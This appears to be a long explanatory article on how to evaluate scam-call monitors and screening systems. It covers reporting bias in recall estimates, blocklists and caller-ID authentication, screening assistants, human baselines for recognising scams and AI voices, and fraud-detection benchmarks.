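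The errors they describe would matter to anyone testing a call monitor. The models sometimes mistook a bank's poor customer service for evidence of a scam. They also too readily treated a company name as a sign of legitimacy, with recall of 0.73 for complaints that named a company and 0.85 for those that didn't. One prompt asked GPT-4 whether the money was stolen or the victim was tricked into giving it. Neither option clearly fits the woman who read out her six-digit code, because she gave away the code and the caller took the money. If GPT-4 chose "stolen", the sorter would reject her complaint whatever the other two answers were, and the scam data would be missing a bank impersonation call.

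### How silence inflates recall

Verification bias is the error that arises when the true label is known only for a selected part of the cases. An example with invented numbers shows how it affects a monitor. Suppose 1,000 scam calls reach people. Half are type A, such as calls from fake bank investigators who empty an account. Victims report 30% of type A calls, and the monitor catches 95% of them. The other half are type B, such as small appeals for a fake charity. Victims report only 5% of type B calls, and the monitor catches 50% of them. Within each type, victims are as likely to report a call the monitor catches as one it misses. The table gives expected numbers, so some entries include half a call.

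| | Scam calls | Caught | Reported | Reported and caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 500 | 475 | 150 | 142.5 |
| Type B | 500 | 250 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 725 | 175 | 155 |

The monitor catches 725 of 1,000 scams, so its true recall is 72.5%. A tester who can see only the reported scams finds that it catches 155 of 175, and so overestimates its recall at 88.6%.

Low reporting alone does not cause this error. If victims reported 5% of both types, the tester would see 50 scams, of which the monitor caught 36.25, and recall would come out at the correct 72.5%. The trouble is that the scams people report are also the ones the monitor catches. In general,

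measured recall = true recall + Cov(r, c) / r̄,

where r is the chance that a victim reports a scam, c is the chance that the monitor catches it, r̄ is the average of r over all scams, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when r and c rise together. Here the second term is 0.0281 / 0.175, or 16.1 percentage points.

The covariance is probably positive in practice. Developers train and adjust monitors on reported scams, so monitors detect those types best. But the covariance could be negative if some scams are easy for software to catch but too crude to take anyone's money, since few people would report them.

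Measured precision falls if the tester treats unreported calls as legitimate. Victims reported 155 of the 725 scams that the monitor caught. The other 570 would count as false alarms, so measured precision could not exceed about 21%, even if the monitor never flagged a legitimate call.

If the monitor warns people instead of only listening, a successful warning prevents the report that would have confirmed it. Majik, the man in Google's anecdote, hung up in time and had no loss to report. Suppose that 80% of the people warned in the invented example hang up in time and report nothing. Reports of caught scams fall from 155 to 31, while the 20 reports of missed scams remain. Measured recall is then 31 out of 51, or 61%, which is below the true figure. If 90% hang up in time, it falls to 44%, so measured recall gets worse as the monitor protects more people. At about 66%, the two errors happen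 to cancel out and measured recall matches the true figure.

### Estimating what the reports miss

Victim surveys reach people who never reported a scam, and they are the best available check on official totals. They work only if people recognise the scam, remember it and are willing to talk about it. AARP describes the situation without calling it a scam, which helps with recognition, but someone then has to establish which payments were fraudulent.

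Surveys are also too small to test a monitor. Only 15% of the scams in Gallup's study began with a phone call, which leaves about 70 cases from more than 5,000 interviews. Even if researchers could match every case to a monitor's output, their estimate of a true recall of 72.5% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But surveys can estimate how often victims report each type of scam, and testers can use those rates to correct their labels.

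That correction weights each reported scam by one over its chance of being reported. In the example, each type A report counts as 3.3 scams and each type B report as 20. The 142.5 caught scams of type A become 475, the 12.5 of type B become 250, and the 175 total reports become 1,000 scams, so recall is again 72.5%.

The method works perfectly there because the reporting rates are known exactly. If the tester believed that victims reported 10% of type B scams instead of 5%, estimated recall would be 80%, and if the tester believed they reported 2%, it would be 63%. The method also assumes that the reported scams of each type are as easy to catch as the unreported ones, and it can't estimate recall for a type that nobody reports, because there are no reports to weight. Type B's estimated recall is based on 25 reports, so chance alone could shift it by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

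Official loss estimates suggest how much such assumptions can change a result. The FTC adjusted its 2023 figures for under-reporting and concluded that losses could be as high as $158.3 billion, according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Research Examines Consumer Awareness, Experiences with Fraud* (2025). That upper figure is more than double Gallup's central estimate for 2025 and lies outside its confidence interval. The years and methods differ, but a gap this large is a reason not to trust any single set of weights.

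By auditing a random sample of unflagged calls, a tester can measure missed scams without guessing why people stay silent. Trained listeners label the sampled calls, and because the tester sets each call's chance of selection, the tester knows how much weight to give it. This would have taken Chadalavada and colleagues little work. If the sorter's recall on the larger set was also 0.84, about a fifth of the rejected complaints were scams, and a random check of 133 would have found about 26 scams.

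Phone calls are harder to audit because scams make up a much smaller share of them. Suppose a million calls include the 1,000 scams, and the monitor misses 275. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged calls would find fewer than three of those on average, and about one such audit in 16 would find none. Testers can find more by sampling more heavily from calls that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this, as long as every other unflagged call still has some chance of selection. Otherwise the audit will miss every scam that the monitor scored far below the threshold.

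An audit also assumes that a listener can recognise a scam from the recording. This is doubtful, because 29% of the labels in Topcuoglu and colleagues' mostly written samples were "uncertain". Where the listener can't tell, a follow-up call to the real bank or charity might settle it. Google's Scam Detection keeps no recordings, so an audit would need volunteers who agree to have their calls stored and heard by strangers. People who are ashamed of having been fooled, or afraid of what their families would do, seem unlikely to volunteer. Without them, the audit would miss some of the same people that the reports miss.

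## What can call screening establish before a conversation begins?

Screening software stops some scam calls before they reach the intended recipient. It may recognise the caller's number, find that the number is faked, or answer the phone and ask who is calling. The recipient can't report the calls it stops, and an LLM monitor that listens to conversations can judge only the calls that remain.

### Blocklists

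The numbers on a blocklist come mostly from complaints and honeypots. Software checks each incoming number against the list and either blocks a matching call or shows a label such as "Scam Likely". The check needs no audio, but it works only if a scammer keeps using a number after somebody has listed it.

*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) estimates how many calls such lists could stop. It compares several sources of US data, including two honeypots and the FTC's file of complaints about unwanted calls. One honeypot, the Robocall Observatory, answers with only "Hello". The other, RRAPTOR, plays recorded prompts to keep the caller talking. The table shows the share of calls to each honeypot that came from numbers on each list.

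| Source of the blocklist | Calls to the Observatory | Calls to RRAPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory | 42.6% | 9.8% |
| RRAPTOR | 16.3% | 55.3% |
| FTC complaints | 21.1% | 12.1% |

These are upper limits, because they include calls made before a number was on the list. Consumers often complained about a number only after it had called the honeypots.

A blocklist works much better on the phone lines whose calls were used to build it, because many callers ring the same lines again. A company that tests a blocklist on its own honeypot could therefore report a blocking rate several times higher than its customers will see. Scripts carry over to other phone lines better than numbers do. Among the RRAPTOR calls that the researchers could group by script, 33.2% used a script that the Observatory had also recorded. This favours detectors that analyse what callers say, although a person or a machine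 has to answer the call first.

### Caller-ID authentication

STIR/SHAKEN is a US system for checking caller ID. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's company verifies it. The signature has one of three levels. At level A, the signing company knows the customer and confirms that the customer is entitled to the number displayed. At level B, it knows the customer but doesn't vouch for the number. At level C, it has no relationship with the caller. Regulators required phone companies to adopt the system by June 2021, with exceptions for smaller ones.

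Even a level A signature doesn't show why somebody is calling. A scammer who gets a real number from a careless phone company can make properly signed calls, and robocallers have adapted by doing this. Prasad and colleagues found that about 60% of the Observatory's calls were signed in November 2021 and about 80% in May 2024. In 2024, 51% of its calls had level A signatures, compared with 30% over the whole period since November 2021. The total number of calls fell over the study's five years, but the researchers could not attribute the decline to any single cause.

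A missing signature is weak evidence too. Older parts of the phone network drop signatures, and the system's hurried introduction left many legitimate calls unsigned. The weight a signature deserves depends on the share of legitimate calls that have one, and honeypots receive too few legitimate calls to measure that share. If 80% of legitimate calls were also signed, a signature would be no evidence either way.

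### Checking with the other phone

Calls from saved contacts usually skip screening, so a contact's number is useful to fake. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes Google's check for faked contact numbers. When a contact calls, their phone also sends an encrypted confirmation to the recipient's phone. If the confirmation is missing, the recipient's phone checks with the contact's phone whether it is making a call. If it isn't, the recipient sees a warning that advises them to hang up. The check is on by default, but both people must use Google's phone app.

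Google's verified financial calls feature works similarly, by checking with a bank's app. It would have stopped the invented call about the £640 payment if the woman had installed a participating bank's app. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* cites a Europol estimate that scammers who fake banks' numbers take $980 million a year worldwide.

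Neither check depends on how the caller sounds, so a cloned voice doesn't help a scammer pass. But both need a number to check against. A scammer who calls from an unfamiliar number and mentions the bank only after the woman answers would probably pass. So would someone using a contact's stolen phone, because that phone really is making the call.

### An assistant that asks questions

When a call comes from an unfamiliar number with no bad history, software has little evidence to use except the caller's own answers. Pandit, Sarker and colleagues built RoboHalt, an assistant that collects those answers (*Combating Robocalls with Phone Virtual Assistant Mediated Interaction*, 2023). It puts calls from approved numbers straight through, blocks calls from blocklisted numbers and answers the rest itself. It then asks two to five questions in varying order. It may ask whom the caller wants to reach,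 tell the caller to hold, or ask them to repeat something. If the owner is called Taylor, it may ask "Did you mean Tiffany?", to which the expected answer is no.

Separate classifiers judge whether each response fits the question. After response number i, a running score moves towards "person" or "recording" by

min(i/3, 1) × log(C / (1 − C)),

where C is the classifier's confidence in its judgement. RoboHalt can stop when the score is at least log 19, or about 2.94, from zero in either direction. The researchers chose this threshold to aim for 5% errors of each kind. Two responses that both point to a person with 95% confidence are just enough, because the first counts for a third of 2.94 and the second for two thirds. RoboHalt also requires most of the individual judgements to agree with the score. If it still hasn't decided after five responses, the majority wins.

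Testers played 72 typical robocall recordings to RoboHalt twice each, and it blocked 95% of the calls. When the recordings began by asking for the phone's owner by name, it blocked 87%. To test how often it blocked human callers, the researchers had 40 volunteers make 160 calls. RoboHalt wrongly blocked 13 of these calls (8.1%), and in ten of the 13 the caller had stayed silent after at least one question. The rate fell to 5% in the volunteers' third and fourth calls, after they had some practice with the system, but a clinic calling a patient for the first time would not have had that practice.

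The 8.1% measures lost human callers, not lost legitimate calls. RoboHalt separates recordings from people, and both groups include scam calls and legitimate ones. Some volunteers played telemarketers or called about car warranties, and RoboHalt was supposed to let them through because they were people. It would tend to block a pharmacy's automated reminder unless the pharmacy's number was on the approved list.

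The study also provides little evidence about callers who lose patience. Half of the conversations with RoboHalt lasted more than 19 seconds, and the longest took 90 seconds. The volunteers knew they were taking part in an experiment, whereas a busy receptionist might hang up. A tester should count such hang-ups against the screen, even though the software didn't block the call. The screen's records can't show how often this happens, because a receptionist who hangs up at the first question leaves the same record as a scammer who does. Measuring it would require test calls from people known to be legitimate, such as clinic staff or couriers, who haven't been told to expect a machine.

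### What a question adds

Some callers reveal their purpose only if somebody responds. Prasad and colleagues describe a robocall that asks for the business owner. When the Observatory stayed silent after its greeting, the call ended within about six seconds. RRAPTOR kept responding, and the caller named a supposed support service and said it needed to clear something up with the owner.

In 66.8% of RRAPTOR's calls, at least 10% of the recording contained sound, compared with 42% of the Observatory's calls. The two honeypots had different phone numbers and recording limits, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. The researchers report that RRAPTOR captured 2,325 callback numbers in 2024, nearly ten times the Observatory's 247. But RRAPTOR also recorded more than nine times as many campaigns, and both honeypots found about 0.15 callback numbers per campaign, so the higher total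 is weak evidence that talking to callers yields more callback numbers from each campaign.

A screening question helps identify human callers only to the extent that machines can't answer it. In RoboHalt's tests, about 92% of calls from people got through, compared with about 5% of calls from ordinary recordings, so a person was about 18 times as likely to get through as a recording. But one of Pandit and colleagues' testers wrote a program that could recognise the questions and choose suitable replies. Its second version got through in 96 of 100 calls, slightly more often than the human volunteers, so passing the test doesn't help distinguish a person from a program like this one.

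The researchers excluded AI callers from the threats RoboHalt was meant to stop, partly because such callers were expensive to build at the time. Ordinary customers now use AI systems to call businesses, so a screen that could still detect AI callers would block some honest ones and still let human scammers through.

Asking questions is still useful for testing an LLM monitor if an honest caller and a scammer would respond differently. A scammer posing as a bank's fraud desk could easily answer "Why are you calling?", so it is better to tell him that the customer will call back on the number printed on her card. The real fraud desk can accept that, but a scammer has to talk her out of it, which gives the monitor something to detect. This kind of test needs a live or simulated caller who can react, because a recording contains only responses to what was said at the time.

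### What phones do in late 2026

Google's Call Screen, on Pixel phones, asks who is calling and why, shows the reply as live text, and declines the call if it detects spam. Google says the feature is off by default. Owners of recent Pixels can choose a protection level, and Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* lists spam, possibly faked numbers and first-time callers as the types of call to screen. According to 9to5Google, the medium and maximum levels decline spam automatically, and the maximum level also screens every unknown number. Google's *Keep your calls private* explains that when the owner screens a call manually, the caller hears that the owner will receive a copy of the conversation. The phone produces the transcript itself, and screening and transcription stop when the owner joins the call.

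Apple (2025) introduced its own Call Screening with iOS 26. An iPhone asks an unknown caller for a name and a reason for calling, puts the caller on hold and shows the reply as text. The owner can then accept, decline or ask for more information, according to MacRumors' *Get Your iPhone to Ask Callers Who They Are Before You Answer*. The owner therefore has to judge whether the stated reason is true. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* says owners can instead silence unknown callers or let them ring normally. Screening doesn't work while the phone is roaming, and it switches off for 24 hours after a call to emergency services.

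A call screen may collect a caller's answer without using it to decide whether to block the call. In 2022, Pandit and colleagues tested Google's Call Screen by varying the caller ID and the content of their calls separately. The caller IDs were 200 ordinary business numbers and the 200 numbers with the most complaints. From each number they made one harmless call, one that played a robocall message and one that stayed silent. Call Screen blocked none of the calls from business numbers, including the robocalls. It blocked 52.2% of the calls from the complained-about numbers regardless of content, so its decisions evidently depended on the number. The result is four years old and may not describe the current product, but repeating the experiment would show whether it does. The same design could test whether an LLM monitor that receives both a number and a transcript uses the transcript.

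Both companies also have protections that act after the owner answers. *iOS 27 adds scam-prevention feature to iPhone, here’s how to enable it* (Christoffel, 2026) points out that screening can't stop a scam if the owner goes along with it. The article describes a new iPhone setting, Impersonation Risk Detection, which looks for suspicious activity in real time and is off by default.

Apple's *Meet Trust Insights* describes an iOS 27 tool that lets apps, such as banking apps, check whether somebody may be coaching the user through a payment. The tool uses signals such as timing and patterns of interaction, without reading the user's messages. It returns "high", "medium" or "unknown", and Apple tells developers never to treat "unknown" as low risk. A call that passes screening deserves the same caution, because there may have been no evidence against it at that point.

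### The calls a monitor actually hears

Screening removes the scam calls that are easiest to detect, so a monitor behind a screen receives a harder mix. Suppose 1,000 scam calls consist of 800 recordings and 200 live callers, and a monitor would catch 95% of the recordings and 60% of the live callers. Tested on all 1,000, it catches 880, a recall of 88%. If a screen first stops 95% of the recordings and none of the live callers, the same monitor receives 40 recordings and 200 live callers. It catches 158 of those 240 calls, a recall of 66%.

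The screen and the monitor together stop 918 of the 1,000 calls, or 92%. That figure is relevant to deciding whether to use both, and the 66% figure to improving the monitor. Errors on legitimate calls also add up. If the screen loses 8% of legitimate unknown callers and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest, together they disrupt 12.6% of those callers (1 − 0.92 × 0.95).

Earlier filters can also keep scam calls from reaching the monitor by treating them as safe. According to Google, in-call Scam Detection runs only on calls already identified as potential scams, and never on calls with contacts. The in-call model therefore never checks a scam call that looks ordinary at that first stage, or one from a contact's phone that a scammer has taken over. A test using only calls the model judged would miss these failures.

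A monitor's test set should therefore come from calls that have passed the same filters as the calls it will monitor in use. Honeypot recordings are a poor substitute because they include many robocalls that a screen would have stopped. A tester could instead run the screen on volunteers' incoming calls, keep everything it lets through, and check a random sample of the calls it blocks or exempts from monitoring. The phone owner's choices also affect which calls get through. On an iPhone, scam calls that reach a conversation are more likely to come from callers who gave a believable reason, so the test set should include these callers and their reasons.

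Monitors need a separate test on unscreened calls, for people who leave screening off or whose phones are roaming. Both the screened and unscreened test sets need replacing when the filters change. For example, many of the bank impersonation calls recorded before Google introduced verified financial calls would no longer reach a monitor on the phone of a participating bank's customer.

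## How well do people recognise a scam call, and is that a fair baseline for a monitor?

When a scam call gets past the filters, the person who answers may still recognise it. A monitor helps only if it catches calls that this person would have fallen for, so its developers need to know how often people fall for scam calls. Surveys of victims are a poor guide, because many victims don't realise they were scammed. A few researchers have instead placed fake scam calls and recorded what people did.

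### When researchers place the call

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 85.6. All of them belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but they weren't told about the experiment in advance. The researchers invented an agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, that supposedly handled files on Social Security and Medicare benefits. In autumn 2021 they sent each person two letters, emailed the 223 who had a valid email address on file, and had a live agent try each person's phone twice. The agent mentioned suspicious activity on the person's account and asked whether a requested change was legitimate.

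Of the 644 people, 441 (68.5%) neither answered the phone nor rang the number in the letter. Another 97 (15.1%) spoke to the agent but were wary, for example refusing to cooperate or asking what the agency was. The remaining 106 (16.4%) engaged without scepticism or gave the agent information.

Yu and colleagues call this last group "conversion". It includes both people who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number and people who confirmed that they had not changed their account, name or address. The woman in the invented call would count too, because she truthfully told the caller that she hadn't spent £640. About 12% of the 644 gave away some personal information, and nearly 5% gave the four digits. The lower figure is the better measure of how many people a thief could have harmed.

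The 68.5% is a poor measure of recognition, since some of those people may have been out. Among the 203 who spoke to the agent, 52% converted. This rate is closer to what a monitor would face, because it would process only answered calls. The true risk could be higher, because the agent applied none of the pressure that real scammers use and the participants were unusually well educated. The invented agency name probably also made people warier, although someone who suspects nothing might naturally ask what an unfamiliar agency does.

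In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) made simulated scam calls to 3,000 staff phones at Arizona State University during one week in March 2017. A recording claimed to come from the IRS, the US tax authority, or from an invented university payroll office, and told the listener to press 1. Anyone who pressed 1 was asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. Each of the ten versions of the call went to 300 phones.

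Of the people called, 256 pressed 1 and 148 (4.93%) entered at least one digit. To protect the participants, the system did not record which digits they pressed, and a few later said they had entered false ones. A message then explained the experiment and asked whether the scam had convinced them. Tu and colleagues subtracted the 37 who said it hadn't, which left 111 people "possibly tricked", or 3.70%. Of those, 35 said it had convinced them and 76 gave no answer. If those 76 resembled the people who did answer, the scam tricked about 72 people, or 2.4%. Embarrassment could have kept some victims from answering, so 3.70% is possible too.

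Pressing a key during a scam call doesn't prove that the person believed it. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings on fake scam calls, and only two legally blind participants pressed 1. Their reasons were a screen reader problem and a wish to waste the scammer's time.

The script made a large difference at Arizona State. Two versions about university pay possibly tricked 39 of 600 people (6.5%), while two otherwise similar IRS versions possibly tricked 3 of 600 (0.5%). Several people who rejected the IRS calls said the IRS doesn't make calls like that. The calls also displayed different area codes, so the story may not explain the whole gap. The most successful version made the phone display the name "W-2 Administration", after a US tax form, and possibly tricked 10.33%. The same message without the name possibly tricked 7%, but the difference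 could be due to chance. Rates ranged from 0.33% to 10.33% in one workplace in one week, so a human baseline is meaningful only if the monitor judges the same scripts as the people.

### What people say they would do

Heiding and colleagues surveyed 4,100 US adults instead of placing calls. Respondents heard recordings or read transcripts of scams, some with AI voices and some with human ones. Across five types of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and the figure reached 36% for scams in which a relative seems to be in distress. The best predictor of people's answers was how persuasive they found the caller.

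The survey's 16.5% is close to Chicago's 16.4% only by coincidence. Everyone in the survey heard or read the scam, whereas most people in the Chicago experiment never spoke to the agent. The survey figure also includes people who said only that they might comply, and respondents risked nothing by saying so. It isn't obvious which way the hypothetical setting biases the result, because a real caller can frighten and hurry people, but a real target can also hang up and ring the relative. The survey is more useful for comparing scripts and voices than for estimating how many people would hand over money.

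*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to the real situation by testing seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let their voice be cloned, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The combination was highly persuasive, although seven pairs are far too few to estimate how often such calls succeed. A monitor without a sample of the relative's or friend's voice would have missed the resemblance that helped mislead the target.

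### Sensitivity and criterion

A person can avoid every scam by trusting nobody. Signal detection theory separates such general suspicion from the ability to tell scam calls from legitimate ones. It assumes that each call arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts for legitimate calls are assumed to follow a bell curve, and those for scam calls follow another of the same width with a higher average. The person says "scam" whenever suspicion passes a cut-off.

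Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate (recall) and the false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A positive c means the person is reluctant to say "scam".

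Suppose a listener recognises 90% of scam calls and wrongly suspects 10% of legitimate ones. Then d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. If the same listener becomes more cautious about accusing callers and wrongly suspects only 1% of legitimate calls, they will recognise only about 59% of scam calls, even though their ability hasn't changed. The table gives other points for the same d′.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Criterion c |
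|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | −1.28 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 1% | 59% | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 1.81 |

The calculation assumes that the two curves have the same width. If some scams sound ordinary and others absurd, the scam curve is wider and the 59% will be wrong. A tester who cares about performance at a 1% false-alarm rate should therefore measure it at that rate, with enough legitimate calls to estimate the rate reliably.

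The experiments in Chicago and Arizona included no legitimate calls, so they cannot provide a false-alarm rate or a d′. Someone who hangs up on every stranger would count as a success in both, even if that person also hangs up on their clinic. To measure judgement, researchers would also have to place legitimate calls from organisations the participants deal with, and count how many people refused them. Those calls would need to resemble scams, or the test would overstate how well people can tell the two apart.

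The same gap weakens some of the evidence that AI assistance helps. In *SCRIPTMIND*, 98 people listened to a fake prosecutor after being told that the caller might be real or a scammer. One group saw an AI model's predictions of what the caller would say next, another got a single warning, and the third got no help. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 6.27 in the group with predictions and 5.23 in the group without help. Everyone heard the scam script, so the predictions may have improved people's judgement, or they may have only made people more suspicious of any caller, including a real prosecutor.

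The paper's tests of the models did include legitimate calls, in which a police officer issues a genuine summons. One Llama model with no extra training caught every scam, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of scams alone, but its accuracy was only 50% because it also flagged essentially every legitimate call.

### Truth bias

People tend to believe what others tell them, which researchers call truth bias. In signal detection terms, this is a high criterion for judging that someone is lying. Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021), in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, examined whether truth bias grows with age. They showed 61 young and 58 older adults 12 videos of people pleading for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted half of these people of murdering the relative.

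Sensitivity was low in both groups, at 0.40 for younger viewers and 0.60 for older ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The criterion differed more clearly, at 0.12 for younger viewers and 0.44 for older ones. At those averages, an older viewer catches about 44% of liars and wrongly accuses 23% of honest people, while a younger viewer catches 53% and wrongly accuses 37%. On this evidence, older people are more trusting but not worse at telling liars from honest people. They also did not say they would give the liars more money, although the donations were hypothetical.

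*Deception detection, transmission, and modality in age and sex* found the reverse, with a d′ of 1.05 for college students and 0.56 for older adults. Both groups showed a truth bias of about the same size. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reports that researchers do not even agree on whether older people are more likely to become victims.

This disagreement affects how a monitor should be designed. If older people mainly have a higher criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they suspect a scam, a general warning could make them as suspicious as younger people, but they would also refuse more calls from real banks. If they have lower sensitivity, they need help telling scam calls from real ones, and a general warning would only exchange one kind of error for another. The evidence is too mixed to justify giving older users a different alarm threshold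 based on age alone.

### Hearing that a voice is artificial

Some studies ask people to recognise AI voices, which is a different task from recognising fraud. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short clips to 22 American listeners. Humans recorded eight of the clips and software generated the other eight from the same four scam scripts. Listeners labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as worse than chance.

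That description is doubtful, because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. A listener who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time would average exactly 37.5%. The d′ of about zero is better evidence that these listeners couldn't hear the difference. Many of them treated hesitations as a sign of a human speaker, but the scripts had the same "uh" and "um" for both kinds of voice.

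Other listeners have done much better. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found an average d′ of 1.30 for generic AI voices, equivalent to about 74% correct answers if listeners favour neither response. Accuracy evidently depends on the voices and the clips.

All 16 clips in Bhatti and colleagues' study were scams, so recognising every AI voice correctly would not have helped listeners detect fraud. One listener decided that a voice was AI and attributed it to the bank's own customer service, apparently thinking that a genuine call could have an artificial voice.

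People have also become more suspicious of real voices. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people and compared them with results from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller attributes the drop to growing distrust of authentic speech rather than a weaker ability to detect signs of synthesis.

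The averages suggest that people became both more suspicious and worse at telling fake speech from real. If they had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, about 80% instead of 71%. The d′ calculated from the averages fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, while the criterion moved slightly towards "fake". The most likely explanation is that newer fakes are harder to distinguish from real speech and that listeners have responded by doubting everything a little more. A machine detector in the same study stayed above 94.5% accuracy, so people are a low baseline for a monitor, at least on this narrow task.

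Information can shift only the criterion, which is how readily listeners label a voice as human. Kirk (2026), in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, ran two experiments with 150 people each. Listeners who read that AI can convincingly reproduce Scottish accents and dialects were less likely to label voices as human, while a plain warning about AI deception had no measurable effect. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* adds that the messages did not make listeners better at telling human and AI voices apart. A campaign like this would still look successful in any test that used only AI voices, because listeners would label fewer of them as human.

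### Which people should the monitor be compared with?

The natural baseline for a monitor is the target of the call, because the monitor exists to protect that person. The target also knows things the monitor doesn't, such as whether she spent £640 at an electronics shop. But she has to judge the call while somebody is hurrying her, and *Perceived Honesty During Vishing Calls* notes that targets show little concern about requests that seem innocuous. A monitor isn't hurried, so it could do better than her without being especially good at recognising fraud. Her behaviour also doesn't reliably show whether she recognised the scam, since people can hang up because they are busy or comply despite their doubts.

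An uninvolved listener is a better baseline for a monitor's judgement than the person being called, because the listener can hear exactly what the monitor receives and has nothing to lose. *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* cites the usual figure for such listeners, an average accuracy of 54% across more than 200 studies of lie detection, where guessing would give 50%. But a monitor with 90% accuracy on scam calls is not necessarily 36 points better than people, because those studies cover many kinds of lies, and a phone scam usually contains a request for money or a code, which can give it away however sincere the caller sounds. For a fair comparison, listeners need to judge the same calls as the monitor.

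A fair comparison between listeners and a monitor also requires similar false-alarm rates. A monitor that catches 80% of scams with a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 2.49. A listener who caught 90% of the same scams but wrongly suspected 30% of legitimate callers would have a d′ of only 1.81, and would catch about 56% of the scams at a 5% false-alarm rate.

A trained reviewer is the most demanding baseline, and the right one if the monitor is to replace a bank's fraud staff. Reviewers can replay the call, look up the number and recognise a script they have heard before. The comparison is unfair if they hear the whole recording but the monitor has to decide halfway through. Training also does not guarantee skill. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training did not make people better at telling AI speech from human speech. In Bhatti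 and colleagues' study, listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 6.4 of the 16 clips right, against 6.0 for the whole group. Both results concern voices, and an experienced fraud investigator would probably pay more attention to what the caller wants.

Reviewers often label the test set, in which case they can't also serve as the baseline. Every disagreement would count as the monitor's error, so the monitor could never beat them, even where it was right. The true labels have to come from another source, such as the bank's records or an experiment in which the researchers decide which calls are scams.

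Even a fair comparison of error rates doesn't show whether the monitor would help. Suppose people fall for 20 of 100 scam calls and a monitor catches 80 of the 100. It would catch about 16 of the 20 that fool people if its errors are unrelated to theirs, but none if the 20 it misses are those same calls. Researchers could test this by placing fake scam calls and genuine calls to volunteers, switching the monitor on for a random half, and recording what people hand over to the scammers and how many genuine callers they turn away.

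## Do high benchmark scores show that a model recognises fraud?

Most published evidence about monitors comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled calls that developers use to score their systems. StreamFraudNet, a detector from September 2026, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.995 on its main test set, meaning that it ranked the scam call above the legitimate one in 99.5% of pairs. This is good evidence that the system can separate the two groups of calls in that test set, but weaker evidence that it recognises fraud, because the groups may also differ in ways unrelated to fraud.

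### From sound to verdict

The simplest detectors transcribe the call and give the transcript to a general-purpose language model with an instruction. Shen and colleagues used "Please analyze the call content and detect whether it is a fraud call", followed by the permitted answers. This instruction doesn't define fraud, so the model applies whatever line between scam and spam it picked up in training. Developers can add example calls to the instruction, or let the model look up information before it answers. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a detector that retrieves company policies and examples of known scams before it judges a conversation, so its operators can update it without retraining the model.

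Other developers fine-tune a model by training it further on labelled calls so that its answers match the labels more often. A small fine-tuned model can be cheap enough to run on every call. But this training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, even an accidental one.

Some models skip the transcript and process the audio directly. This avoids transcription errors and preserves tone of voice and background noise. Qwen2-Audio, for example, is a language model that accepts sound as well as text. The extra information doesn't always help. The models that Eren and colleagues tested on Turkish calls did better with transcripts.

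### TeleAntiFraud-28k and SAFE-QAQ

The best-known benchmark for audio models is TeleAntiFraud-28k, a set of 28,511 Mandarin conversations with audio, text and written reasoning about each verdict. The conversations consist of transcripts of real calls read out by speech software, a language model's variations on real transcripts, and further scams acted out by AI agents. The public version contains no real recordings. Models have to name the scenario, decide whether the call is fraudulent, and name the type of fraud.

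*SAFE-QAQ* (2026) starts from a version of Qwen2-Audio that had already been fine-tuned on this dataset, and improves it by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same call, and a simple program awards each one 5 points for a correct verdict and 1 for the required format. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

(its points − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

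Suppose the model writes four answers in the right format and three of them are correct. The correct ones get 6 points each and the wrong one gets 1, so the average is 4.75 and the standard deviation is about 2.17. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. In a second stage, the model trains on its shortest correct answers and is penalised for long ones, which cuts the length of its reasoning by almost half. A third stage trains it to give a verdict before the call ends.

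On the fraud question, the original Qwen2-Audio scored an F1 of 58.5 out of 100. Fine-tuning raised this to 84.8, and reinforcement learning to 90.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on calls from the same dataset as the test calls. DeepSeek R1, an off-the-shelf model that read transcripts, scored 79.3.

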